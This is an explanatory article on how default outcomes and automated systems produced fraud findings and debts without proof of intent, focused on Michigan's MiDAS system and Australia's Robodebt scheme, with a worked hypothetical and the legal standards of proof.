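# Human review and default outcomes in automated fraud determinations

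## What a fraud finding requires and how a default can supply it

A fraud determination is an official finding that someone obtained money by knowingly making a false statement or concealing information. It usually carries a penalty on top of any repayment. Benefit agencies, tax offices and companies that pay claims now use software for much of the work that leads to such findings. The software compares records, picks out cases, sends letters, tracks deadlines and, in some systems, issues the decision.

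Every administrative procedure also needs a default outcome, the result if the person does nothing. An unsigned application lapses, and an uncontested tax bill becomes final. When the default outcome is a fraud determination, an agency can find that a person lied without anyone checking whether she did. The debate over human review, meaning any examination of a case by a person, is largely about whether someone should have to check, and when.

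### Fraud, error and ineligibility

A person is ineligible when she does not meet the conditions for a payment. An overpayment is money paid beyond what the rules allow, whoever made the mistake, and a debt is the sum the agency claims back. None of these implies that anyone lied. *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the U.S. Congress, treats improper payments and fraud as distinct but overlapping concepts. Improper payments include underpayments and payments for which the agency lacks the paperwork. Agency officials can decide that a payment was improper, but according to the report, only a court or another adjudicative process can determine fraud. The $186 billion in improper payments that federal agencies estimated for fiscal 2025, cited in GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026), is therefore not an estimate of fraud.

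Washington State breaks the accusation into parts. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Fraud defined* (2007), which covers unemployment benefit, all of the following must be present:

- the person made a statement or provided information;
- the statement was false;
- she knew it was false, or did not know whether it was true or false;
- it concerned a fact material to her benefits;
- she intended the agency to rely on it.

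Records can often settle whether a statement was false and whether it changed the payment, but a wage record is little evidence of what the person knew and intended. Definitions elsewhere also cover intentionally concealing or withholding facts, as the State of Connecticut's *Intentional Program Violation* (2022) does for food aid. Knowledge does not always require certainty, since GAO's auditors count deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth alongside actual knowledge.

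An honest mistake is not fraud under these requirements. A Maine rule, reprinted in a workers' rights group's collection of state overpayment rules (NELP, 2015), treats a wrong report of earnings as an error, not fraud, if there is no evidence that the claimant knew it was false. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Public Sector Fraud Authority Civil Penalties Code of Practice* (2026) similarly defines "individual error" as inaccurate or incomplete information with no suggestion of fraudulent intent.

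Official statistics can use the word "fraud" more loosely. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), estimates that the department overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, in the year to March 2026. It attributes overpayments worth 2.2% of spending to fraud, 0.6% to claimants' errors and 0.4% to officials' errors. A suspicion of intent is enough for an overpayment to count as fraud. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), statisticians also assume fraud when a claimant does not supply requested evidence and the claim ends. DWP recently began checking whether these people provided the evidence when they reclaimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and removing the assumed fraud if they did. That change alone reduced the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

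### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

Whoever alleges fraud normally has the burden of proof. In the U.S. Tax Court, a taxpayer who disputes a bill generally has to show that it is wrong, but the court's *Rule 142* puts the burden on the tax authority when the issue is intent to evade tax.

How much proof the accuser needs depends on the standard. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for US federal juries, defines "preponderance of the evidence" as evidence that a claim is "more probably true than not true". "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* requires it to leave "a firm belief or conviction" that the claim is highly probable, which is still less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The instruction doesn't define "highly probable" as a percentage. Suppose the evidence in each of a hundred cases makes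 it 60% likely that the claimant knew her statement was false. An agency should find fraud in none of them under the higher standard, but under the lower one it could find fraud in all hundred and would be wrong in about forty.

American courts use the lower standard in most civil cases because it lets both sides share the risk of error about equally, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay. Courts depart from it when a statute or the Constitution demands more, or in rare cases of unusual government coercion, such as taking away citizenship. The Court's examples of cases under the lower standard include securities fraud and a civil-penalty suit, so calling something fraud does not by itself require stronger proof.

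The same accusation can thus require different amounts of proof. Washington requires "clear, cogent, and convincing" evidence for unemployment fraud and, under the Washington Administrative Code's *What is the standard the department will use to determine fraud* (2026), for paid-leave fraud. The British code uses the balance of probabilities, or "more likely than not". In Massachusetts, UI Policy and Performance (2015), which writes guidance for the state's unemployment adjudicators, set the test as whether the person more probably than not knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was inaccurate. "Should have known" also makes the test easier to meet, because it can cover people who were merely careless.

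### From flag to collection

A case usually begins with a flag, a signal that a record deserves checking. Often the flag is a data mismatch, meaning that two records about the same person disagree. The U.S. Department of Labor (2022) describes a shared data hub that cross-matches unemployment claims submitted by states against other datasets for "suspicious attributes". Software can do all of this alone, at a volume no office could handle by hand. A risk score, an estimate of how likely a case is to involve fraud or error, also helps identify which cases to check by ranking them.

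The next step is the inquiry, in which software can send the questions, count the days and store the reply. The U.S. Department of Labor told state agencies in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) that staff must also independently verify what a cross-match finds, tell the claimant about any conflict in the evidence and let her rebut it. The department added in later guidance that contacting only the employer is not enough. The time allowed for a reply can be short. Under UI Policy and Performance's *Fraud/Fault Determinations under §69(a) and 25(j) of Chapter 151A* (2015), Massachusetts claimants had 14 days to answer questions about a discrepancy and five days to answer questions about fraud or fault.

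Software can make a determination without a person deciding the case, which is called auto-adjudication. It uses a logic tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, to turn answers or the lack of them into a finding. The U.S. Department of Labor does not allow auto-adjudication of fraud in state unemployment benefits, reasoning that conflicting evidence calls for judgments of credibility and intent.

Software can also write and send the notice. The department wants the notice to set out the facts, the reasons, the legal basis, the possible penalties and how to appeal. A template can fill those fields, but if nobody reasoned about the claimant's intent, the only reason it can give is the rule that produced the result. On appeal, software can log the request and reject it as late, but the hearing needs an impartial tribunal. Collection is also easy to automate, for instance through deductions from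 later benefits. States may not start collecting before an official determination, but how well this protects claimants depends entirely on how the agency reached that determination.

### Three routes to a default finding

A hypothetical claimant, Nora Beck, works for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter at $1,040 a week, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefits for the remaining eight weeks. She correctly reports no earnings for each of those eight weeks. Her employer reports $5,200 in wages for the quarter. The agency's software spreads that sum evenly over 13 weeks, gets $400 a week, and flags a mismatch with her eight reports of no earnings.

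The agency might send Beck a form pre-filled with $400 as her earnings for each week on benefit, and that figure stands unless she corrects it. She supposes that the agency has better records than she does and leaves it alone. The software then treats the $400 as true and her earlier reports of zero earnings as false, and it applies a rule that counts a gap of that size as misrepresentation. The agency has assumed from her failure to edit a form that her reports were false, and from the size of the gap that she knew it.

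Or the agency might ask her to explain the mismatch within ten days. The letter goes to an online account that she stopped checking when she found work. On the eleventh day the software records fraud. The missed deadline gives the agency no new information about her wages. To infer fraud from it, the agency has to assume that she saw the letter, that an innocent person would have answered it, and that she knew her reports were false when she made them.

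In the last version she does reply. A question asks whether she understood that she had to report all earnings while on benefit, and she ticks yes. The logic tree combines the yes with the mismatch and returns fraud. This is a scored response, and its flaw is less obvious, because it looks like an admission. Her answer shows that she knew the rule. It does not show that she knew she was breaking it, and she was not. (Michigan's unemployment agency reached fraud findings both from missed deadlines and from ticked answers.)

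Beck's case is extreme because she owes nothing. Suppose instead that $180 of the wages came from a shift she worked in her first week on benefit and forgot to report. Her statement for that week was false, it may well have raised her payment, and the agency can reasonably ask her to repay the excess. Yet on each route the agency would still lack evidence that she knew the statement was false. Intent is usually the element that goes unproved, since the wage record can confirm most of the others.

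An agency doesn't need a confession to find fraud. Washington's rule allows circumstantial evidence, and an adjudicator could fairly infer that a claimant knew her reports were false if she had drawn a wage every week for months while reporting zero. But under the same rule, fraud "cannot be presumed," so the adjudicator has to make that inference from the evidence in the case.

Under some procedures, a fraud case can proceed by default, but the default does not supply the finding. Under the British code, an officer must first develop evidence that meets the civil standard and then send a notice of intent with reasons. The person has at least 28 days to respond. If she does not, the penalty goes ahead on the evidence and reasons the officer has already set out. For food aid, a rule published by the Iowa Legislature (2018) lets a hearing proceed when the accused person fails to appear, but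 the presiding officer must still decide whether the evidence of an intentional violation is clear and convincing. People accused of food-aid fraud can also waive the hearing, and in Connecticut a signed waiver counts as a finding. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency behind the program, advises that investigators should not offer a waiver unless they would be willing to take the same evidence to a hearing.

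### Where a person can stand

A person can open a fraud case, decide it, sign off on it or hear the appeal. The person who opens a case judges only whether the flag is worth pursuing, while the person who decides it has to weigh the evidence on each element of fraud. Whoever signs off checks a result that a colleague or a program has already reached. A hearing officer sees only the cases that people appeal.

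The British code has people in all of these positions: staff who choose which referrals to adopt, an Authorised Officer who decides on the penalty, a more senior officer who reviews it on request, and then a court or tribunal. But the Cabinet Office says the internal review "is not a reinvestigation". The senior officer considers whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time, and will not normally look at new material. This is a sensible check on an officer who has weighed the evidence, but if the finding were automatic, the reviewer would have little to examine beyond the mismatch and the person's failure to respond.

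A name on a file is therefore weak evidence that anyone judged the case. It may belong to an employee who opened the case months before the software closed it, a supervisor who approved several hundred findings in a batch, or a manager whose signature the software prints on every letter. The Department of Labor's wording is ambiguous. In one passage the Department bars automated determinations of overpayment or fraud "without the input of agency staff", and opening a file is arguably input. In another it requires staff to make the fraud determination themselves. The stricter reading is close to what people mean by meaningful human involvement, which is review by someone with the evidence, competence, time and authority to reach a different result. Legal tests for it vary. In Beck's case, a practical test would be whether the file contains anything a person wrote about what she knew.

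### Counting wrong findings

In debates about benefit systems, the false positive rate usually means the share of flagged people who turn out to be eligible. (Statisticians call this the false discovery rate, and keep "false positive rate" for the share of eligible people whom a system flags.) The reversal rate is the share of re-examined findings that a reviewer or tribunal overturns. Suppose that a system flags 1,000 people and, by default, finds fraud against all of them:

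| What was true | Fraud findings | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible and correctly paid | 600 | 40 | 38 |
| Overpaid by mistake | 300 | 15 | 10 |
| Committed fraud | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 48 |

The false positive rate is 600 in 1,000, or 60%. That might be tolerable for a flag that only sends a file to an investigator. But it understates the share of wrong fraud findings, because the 300 people whom the agency overpaid by mistake did not commit fraud either. In all, 900 of the 1,000 findings are wrong.

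The reversal rate is 48 in 60, or 80%. The agency could also accurately say that 952 of its 1,000 findings still stand. But if it re-examined a random hundred findings with full evidence, it should expect to overturn about ninety. Appeals are not a random sample. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which raises the reversal rate. Someone who never opened the first letter may not open the notice of the finding either, so she would not appeal and her wrong finding would not be counted.

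## Michigan: fraud found from a missed deadline or a ticked answer

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It could record a fraud determination against a claimant and start collecting the penalty without anyone at the agency deciding the case. Its design included two of the routes in Nora Beck's hypothetical case, the missed deadline and the scored answer.

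The fullest account of MiDAS comes from a lawsuit that five claimants brought against agency officials and two contractors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (December 2020) describes how the system worked, and the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (March 2021) adds testimony from the people who ran it. Judge David Lawson wrote both before any trial to decide which claims could go forward, so he left several factual disputes open.

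### From mismatch to garnished wages

A case could begin when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a worker had claimed, or when a former employer disputed the worker's eligibility. The software then sent the worker a questionnaire. Claimants had 14 days to answer if they dealt with the agency by post and 10 if they had chosen electronic correspondence. Those in the second group received an email telling them to check their account on MiWAM, the agency's website, where the software had posted the form.

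The questionnaire stated that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up. It listed the penalties for intentional false statements but did not explain what the agency suspected or on what evidence. It stated that the agency would issue "a determination based on available information" if the claimant did not respond, but did not say that this would be a determination of fraud.

When the reply arrived or the deadline passed, MiDAS applied the agency's logic trees, usually at night, and recorded a result. After a default finding of fraud, it produced three documents. The first gave the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid, for instance that the claimant had quit her job. The second, which had the same title and form number, contained the finding that she had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. The third listed the overpayments and a penalty of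 two to four times the sum overpaid, with the higher rates applying to sums of $500 or more.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. The notices did not mention that she could appeal later if she had a good reason for the delay. If she did not appeal, MiDAS sent a letter demanding repayment, the penalty and interest. If she did not pay, MiDAS asked the federal and state tax authorities to intercept her tax refunds, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages. For garnishment, staff checked that the claimant was behind on her payments, warned her by letter and could agree a payment plan. But the head of the collection unit testified that her staff had no role in deciding whether a claimant had committed fraud or how much she owed, and she had no power to stop collection.

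Fraud cases increased immediately after the launch. By the following year the agency had established nearly 27,000 of them, according to a memo cited by Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper. The number of findings is weak evidence of how much fraud there was, because the system had changed what was required for a finding.

### Two ways to be found fraudulent

A claimant who missed the deadline received a default determination that she had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information. This rule was older than the software. The agency's previous questionnaire had warned people that failing to respond would lead to a fraud determination, and had explained the case against them. The one that the claimant Hyon Pak received in 2012 stated that his employer had reported him for not turning up to work and had documented an overpayment, "which will result in misrepresentation (FRAUD)".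 Under MiDAS, the agency still found fraud when people didn't respond, but it removed the warning and the explanation and no longer needed an employee to apply the rule.

A claimant who did answer the multiple-choice questionnaire could still receive a fraud finding, because the logic trees treated some answers as proof of intentional fraud. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems, says one question asked claimants whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. According to the District Court, the software found intentional fraud whenever a claimant chose certain options, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

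Bridge Michigan, a news organisation, found one such option, "I needed the money", in court records and legislative testimony. Almost anyone claiming unemployment benefit could truthfully tick that box. It gives their reason for applying but doesn't show whether they knew that something on their form was wrong. In March 2020, more than four years after the agency had stopped making these decisions automatically, a claimant who had made an innocent mistake could still be accused of fraud for choosing it.

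### Why the software could not judge intent

MiDAS was not programmed to decide whether a claimant had intended to mislead the agency. It could use wage figures, an employer's account, a date and a set of ticked boxes to establish that two records disagreed. A disagreement can also result from an employer's error or a dispute over pay, as the report in the AI Incident Database points out, and MiDAS could not investigate either.

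An adjudicator would have had to look elsewhere for evidence of intent, for example at what the agency had told the claimant about reporting her earnings and how she explained the error. The old questionnaires invited handwritten explanations, which an employee had to read and enter. The new one, Form 1713, collected answers that software could score, so it gathered less information about intent.

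None of this forced the agency to let MiDAS issue fraud findings. A logic tree can end in any instruction its designers choose, including sending the file to an examiner. The agency could have used the software to calculate overpayments and left its staff to judge intent.

### What the consultants advised

The agency began planning MiDAS when it was short of money. By 2010 Michigan owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment benefits, and auditors had told the agency that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, the auditors thought this reluctance might have cost between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years. The state's 2010 request for bids listed reducing "the costs of operations" as an aim.

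CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, studied the agency's fraud work, helped write the request for bids and later ran the office that managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its GenTax product. The agency gave FAST the logic trees, and FAST turned them into code. The contract also covered the templates for questionnaires and notices, but witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the wording.

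CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. The staff may have been letting dishonest claimants off, or they may have been declining to call people dishonest without evidence. A total of overpayments doesn't show which. CSG's advice on the questionnaire followed from the first explanation. It suggested offering fewer of the answers that led to findings of no fraud, such as those attributing an overpayment to a mistake.

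The agency did not follow some of CSG's other advice, which would have given claimants more protection. But it accepted CSG's proposal to spread earnings evenly over a period, a practice the District Court described as "falsified evidence".

| CSG's advice | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Offer fewer answers that lead to a finding of no fraud | Introduced a form with potentially incriminating multiple-choice answers |
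| Spread earnings evenly over the period when neither employer nor claimant supplies credible figures | Adopted it |
| Retitle the questionnaire so that claimants know it concerns fraud | Did not adopt it |
| State the basis for the suspicion and the sums at stake | Did not adopt it |
| Make clear that replying is not optional | Removed the existing warning about not replying |
| Have the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it | Allowed the software to issue the decision |

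Under CSG's recommendation, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have had to send the case to a manager for approval, while one who agreed could have let the result stand. This was a weakness, because with a large caseload, agreeing would have been easier. But a person would still have reviewed the logic tree's result before it reached the claimant.

CSG's position was also inconsistent. The request for bids it helped write required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The system also had to issue determinations automatically when one or both parties had not answered the questionnaire. Judge Lawson noted in his first opinion that CSG had not recommended purely automated decisions. In his second, he held that the evidence allowed the inference that CSG had influenced the agency's choice to make them.

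### The lawyer who objected

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer, directed the agency from 2008 to 2011 and later led its policies and procedures group. He testified that he "recommended against the fraud finding decision trees", that the agency ignored him, and that he repeated the request when nothing changed. He thought a fraud determination needed "competent material and substantial evidence", which a missed deadline does not supply.

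Geskey was a defendant when he gave this testimony and had reason to distance himself from the logic trees. It is unclear whether he warned Steve Arwood, who led the agency when it introduced MiDAS, Sharon Moffet-Massey, who took over in April 2014, or both. The District Court nevertheless accepted that he could not be responsible for rules he had opposed, but it allowed the claim about his part in approving the forms to continue. He confirmed that he had not personally reviewed whether certain forms were legally sufficient. Another manager, Clayton Tierney, recalled that he and Geskey had looked into whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud and had concluded that it did not.

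Even with those reservations, the testimony suggests that someone inside the agency had identified the central problem, which was that the rules produced fraud findings without evidence of intent, and had told a person with the authority to change the rules.

### Patti Jo Cahoo's case

Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five claimants named in the lawsuit, collected benefits from January to June 2013. She had chosen to receive correspondence electronically and understood that she was responsible for checking her email and her MiWAM account. Her former employer told the agency that she had quit voluntarily. On May 2, 2014, ten months after her benefits ended, an examiner reviewed her file and opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to her account and sent her an email telling her to check the account.

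As a green claimant, Cahoo had ten days to respond, but she did not reply. She said that she had not known about the questionnaire, that the email was generic, and that she had no reason to check her account because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency then took more than a year to reach its decision, so it would have had time to try to contact her again.

The agency issued its decision on May 27, 2015, based on her failure to respond. One notice stated that she had left her job for "other personal reasons". The other accused her of intentionally misleading the agency or concealing information, without identifying any false statement. The agency demanded repayment of $7,095 in benefits and added a penalty of four times that sum, $28,380. These add up to $35,475, although the court's opinion gives the total as $34,475.

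If Cahoo did quit, the agency may have had good grounds to reclaim the $7,095, and the employer's statement was evidence that she had. The other $28,380 depended on her having lied about quitting, and the agency's only evidence of that was an unanswered form.

Her own account has problems. She conceded that the questionnaire and notices were in her MiWAM account, and that she periodically deleted the agency's emails and neglected its letters because she was not seeking benefits. The agency's records show that someone opened the account 22 times between the posting of the questionnaire and the decision. She testified that she had probably seen the documents, but said of one, "I may not have read it. I honestly don't know." She first said she learned of the finding only when she filed for bankruptcy. Her later testimony suggests she knew something earlier, because she had worked out that she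 might owe about $12,000 and had told her lawyer, whose advice led her to check her credit report and discover the real figure.

These facts weaken her complaint that the agency never told her, a question Judge Lawson left for trial. They do much less to support the fraud finding. Even if Cahoo saw the questionnaire the day it arrived and carelessly ignored it, the form did not tell her what she was accused of, and her failure to respond would not show whether she had lied to the agency in 2013. The agency reversed the finding in 2017, after agreeing in another lawsuit to re-examine its automated decisions.

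### Staff applied the same rules

Gilman (2026), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, discusses MiDAS under the heading of "robo-adjudication". The two contractors rejected that kind of description. They called auto-adjudication a "myth" and argued that agency examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases and that the software performed only a clerical step at the end.

MiDAS logged each case as it moved from "pending adjudication" to "determination issued" to "issue closed". Beside each change, the log showed an employee's name, or the word "batch" if the software had made the change. An employee had opened Cahoo's case. The agency's witness on her file believed that an examiner had also taken the steps that led to the finding, though he had not seen the log. An employee also opened the file of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but "batch" made the later changes,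 within several seconds of each other and between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still attributed the decisions to an examiner.

Michelle Davison's case is the most revealing of the five because people handled her file at nearly every stage without finding out what she had to say. Employees' names appear beside every entry in the relevant period except one. The agency had sent her a questionnaire at an address she thought she had already left, and its first notice came back undeliverable. She phoned in December 2014 with a new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and about two weeks later the agency issued a fraud determination. She eventually won a late appeal.

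Agency staff used the same logic trees as the software, and those trees required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not respond. The District Court wrote that the trees "compelled" the result whether an employee or MiDAS applied them. An examiner who applies such trees provides human review in the broadest sense, but she has no authority to reach a different result. The director was even further removed from the decisions. Her name appeared on the questionnaires and notices under the words "authorized by", but none of the claimants alleged that she had personally taken part in their cases.

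Judge Lawson dismissed Hyon Pak's claim, partly because people had worked from actual evidence in his case, although "Batch" appears in his log too. Pak had answered three of the older questionnaires in his own words, and an employee had entered his replies. Another employee swore that she had decided the case on the information she had, including an earlier fraud determination against him. The agency later reversed its findings against Pak as well.

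### Why the agency switched it off

Moffet-Massey turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. She testified that employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often. It was treating problems such as registration or late filing as fraud. These problems can make a payment improper but do not generally involve deception.

On the court's evidence, this was an internal decision. The earliest correspondence with the U.S. Department of Labor about automated findings dates from September 2015, a month after the decision, and the department formally objected in November. Moffet-Massey replied in September that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no substantive limit on auto-adjudication. She did not concede that the practice had been unlawful. Geskey had drafted the reply despite his objections to the logic trees.

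The change stopped the software from deciding fraud cases by itself, but the District Court found no sign that Moffet-Massey had dealt with the rule that treated silence as fraud. The manager whose team wrote the forms could not recall any changes to them between 2013 and 2017. An employee who took over from the software in September 2015 could therefore have sent the same questionnaire and still inferred fraud from a missed deadline.

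### Michigan's system since then

Michigan later passed a law against fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and by 2020 staff had to review every accusation of unemployment fraud. MiDAS stayed in use. In the first months of the pandemic, it flagged about 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, according to Bridge Michigan. These flags were not fraud determinations, but they stopped payments, and many people waited weeks or months for their money. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants before becoming the agency's director, acknowledged that MiDAS still raised too many eligibility questions for staff to investigate.

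MiDAS was also still programmed to link mismatches to penalties. In its response to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that when information about an important fact in an ordinary unemployment claim conflicted, MiDAS could stop payment and create an issue on the claim. That issue established overpayments and, "if applicable", fraud penalties. MiDAS also sent a questionnaire to resolve the conflict.

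Replacing the system took longer than planned. The agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte for the work in 2022, at a projected cost of $78 million over ten years, and Government Technology reported that the new system would be in place by 2025. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025) gave summer 2026 as the date for moving benefit claims. The replacement, MiUI, opened to claimants on November 9, 2026. Throughout 2025 and for most of 2026, claimants were still using the old system, with its automatic fraud decisions switched off.

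Recent changes to the repayment rules concern debt more than fraud. In October 2025 the agency's current director, Jason Palmer, defended collecting old overpayments in a newspaper column, *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants* (2025). The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026) reported that a law that took effect in July 2026 lets people who owe money apply for a waiver more often and allows some appeals to share a single hearing. A waiver can spare someone from repaying benefits, but it does not establish that they were honest.

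The agency promises "robust anti-fraud capabilities" in MiUI, along with forms and letters in plain language, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). Clearer letters would address one of the main faults in the MiDAS questionnaire if they also tell claimants what the agency suspects. State officials say automating routine work will leave staff more time for complicated claims, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026). An agency spokeswoman once gave Northern Express a similar reason for MiDAS, which was supposed to detect fraud and free up resources for helping people. Whether staff spend that time on fraud cases depends on who decides them in MiUI and what happens when a claimant does not answer, and the launch announcements cover neither.

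The agency's response to late filing, one of the problems that MiDAS had labelled as fraud, was encouraging during the move to MiUI. The move involved a week's shutdown and a switch from fortnightly to weekly certification, the regular report that claimants make to keep their benefits, so some people received notices that they had certified late. The agency asked them to answer any questionnaire promptly and said it would review each situation individually. In most cases, it expected to find that the certification was not late or that the shutdown was a good reason for the delay. But MiUI also ended certification by telephone, so more claimants will have to deal with the agency through an online account, which is where Cahoo's questionnaire went unanswered.

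## Pre-filled figures and risk scores in Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan's software found fraud when people missed a deadline or ticked the wrong box. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on figures that the agency supplied and claimants left uncorrected, like the $400 on Nora Beck's form.

Robodebt raised debts, not fraud determinations, although ministers often spoke of the two together. The government announced the scheme alongside a drive against welfare fraud that involved seconded police officers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, who told people on television in December 2016 that they would have to repay their debts and "may end up in prison". Catherine Holmes, who led the later Royal Commission into the scheme, wrote in the preface to her report that the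 evidence showed that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. The preface is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The scheme is still the clearest case of a pre-filled answer. The agency showed people a number, asked them to confirm it, and used their agreement or silence for a purpose it had not explained. It also added a penalty fee to many of the debts, which implied that the person was at fault.

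### A figure to confirm

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices known as Centrelink, compared the earnings claimants had reported with those employers had reported to the tax office. Claimants reported every fortnight because their entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but an employer's figure covered a whole period of employment, which could be a full financial year. The department treated a discrepancy between the two as a sign of possible overpayment.

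Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the agency's staff, lists four versions of the programme. The version that made it notorious, the Online Compliance Intervention, started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated it after a surge of complaints. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) writes that the first letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their employment income. The letter warned that the department would otherwise update their details using the enclosed tax-office information.

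Until January 2017 the letter did not include a telephone number for the compliance team. The Royal Commission found that staff had left the number out, after taking advice on "behavioural insights", so that people would have to respond online.

The online form showed the employer's name, the period of employment and the total earned. People could enter a fortnightly breakdown instead, but many did not realise this or see why it mattered. One complainant, whom Glenn calls Mr S, had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He confirmed his total for 2011–12 because it was correct. The system spread it over his whole period of employment and charged him A$3,777.43. When he updated his income details, the debt fell to zero.

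Mr S had truthfully answered the question on the screen, but the department used his answer for a different question, how much he had earned in each fortnight. Michigan made the same mistake when it treated the questionnaire answer "I needed the money" as evidence of fraud.

If someone didn't reply, the system sent a reminder after 14 days and then automatically applied the tax-office figure. The letters concerned benefits paid up to about five years earlier and went to an online account or the last address on file. Another complainant, Ms B, had claimed for six weeks in 2010–11. While she was overseas, her letters went to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years.

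The department had good reason to expect that the default outcome would decide most cases. In its 2015 pilot, roughly 60% of people made no contact after the first letter, about 20% made contact and chose to go ahead with the tax-office figure, and about 20% made contact but did something else. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

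### How averaging created debts

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit | Not claimed | Claimed |
| Earnings she reported | None required | A$0 |
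| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

A woman's employer reports that she earned A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. She was on benefit for 13 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$13,000 that she did not declare.

The debt would be smaller than A$13,000, because a benefit falls by less than the amount earned. Under a simplified rule that takes away 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

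The result depends heavily on the dates her employer supplies. If the employer states that she worked only for the first 13 fortnights, the system divides A$26,000 by 13 and calculates that she had no earnings while on benefit. But employers could give just the financial year. Ms H, another person who complained to Glenn, said she had left a job in November 2010 and told Centrelink so when she claimed benefit. The tax-office data showed her working there until the following June. She received a debt of A$5,874.53, which the department eventually reduced to zero.

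Averaging can also understate what a person owes. A man might earn nothing for 13 fortnights, then claim benefit and earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 while reporting zero. His annual total is also A$26,000, so the system finds the same A$13,000 of undeclared income, although he concealed A$26,000. The system cannot tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one using only an annual total. Michigan's practice of spreading earnings evenly over a period had the same weakness.

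When Glenn asked, the department had not estimated how many debts were too high or too low. The best-known number in the public debate was 20%, the share of people contacted who turned out to have no debt after they explained the discrepancy. Critics called this an error rate. Glenn disagreed because asking someone about a mismatch is not an error, and the previous manual process had produced a similar share. His point was fair, but the figure did not show that the debts were correct, because it counted only people who had successfully explained the discrepancy. The other 80% included anyone who wrongly received a debt because they had not replied or had confirmed a correct annual total.

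### The ten per cent fee

The department could add a 10% "recovery fee" to a debt. By Glenn's summary of the law, the fee was for people who had refused or failed to provide information without a reasonable excuse. The online system added it automatically if a person made no contact or replied that no personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income accurately. Someone who had declared everything correctly would naturally give that reply.

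The letters sent from July 2016 warned of the fee without mentioning the exception for a reasonable excuse. In August, the department added an explanation to the first letter, but not to the reminder or the debt notice.

The fee implied wrongdoing, though it was not a fraud determination. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it. To charge a penalty, the department had to conclude that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, and it needed "correspondingly compelling evidence". Later internal legal advice seems to have been based on the assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". In the worked example, the department would have charged the woman another A$585 for misreporting her income, although she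 had reported it correctly.

The department changed its practice in early 2017, but Glenn gives two accounts of the change. In his summary, he writes that the department stopped automatically charging the fee to people who responded. In a later passage, he writes that it also stopped doing so for people who had never made contact. If the summary is right, the department kept automatically charging the people least likely to have seen the letter.

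### The checks that Robodebt removed

Before Robodebt, the department found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the claimant. If that did not settle the matter, the officer could require the employer to hand over payroll records showing the claimant's fortnightly pay. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

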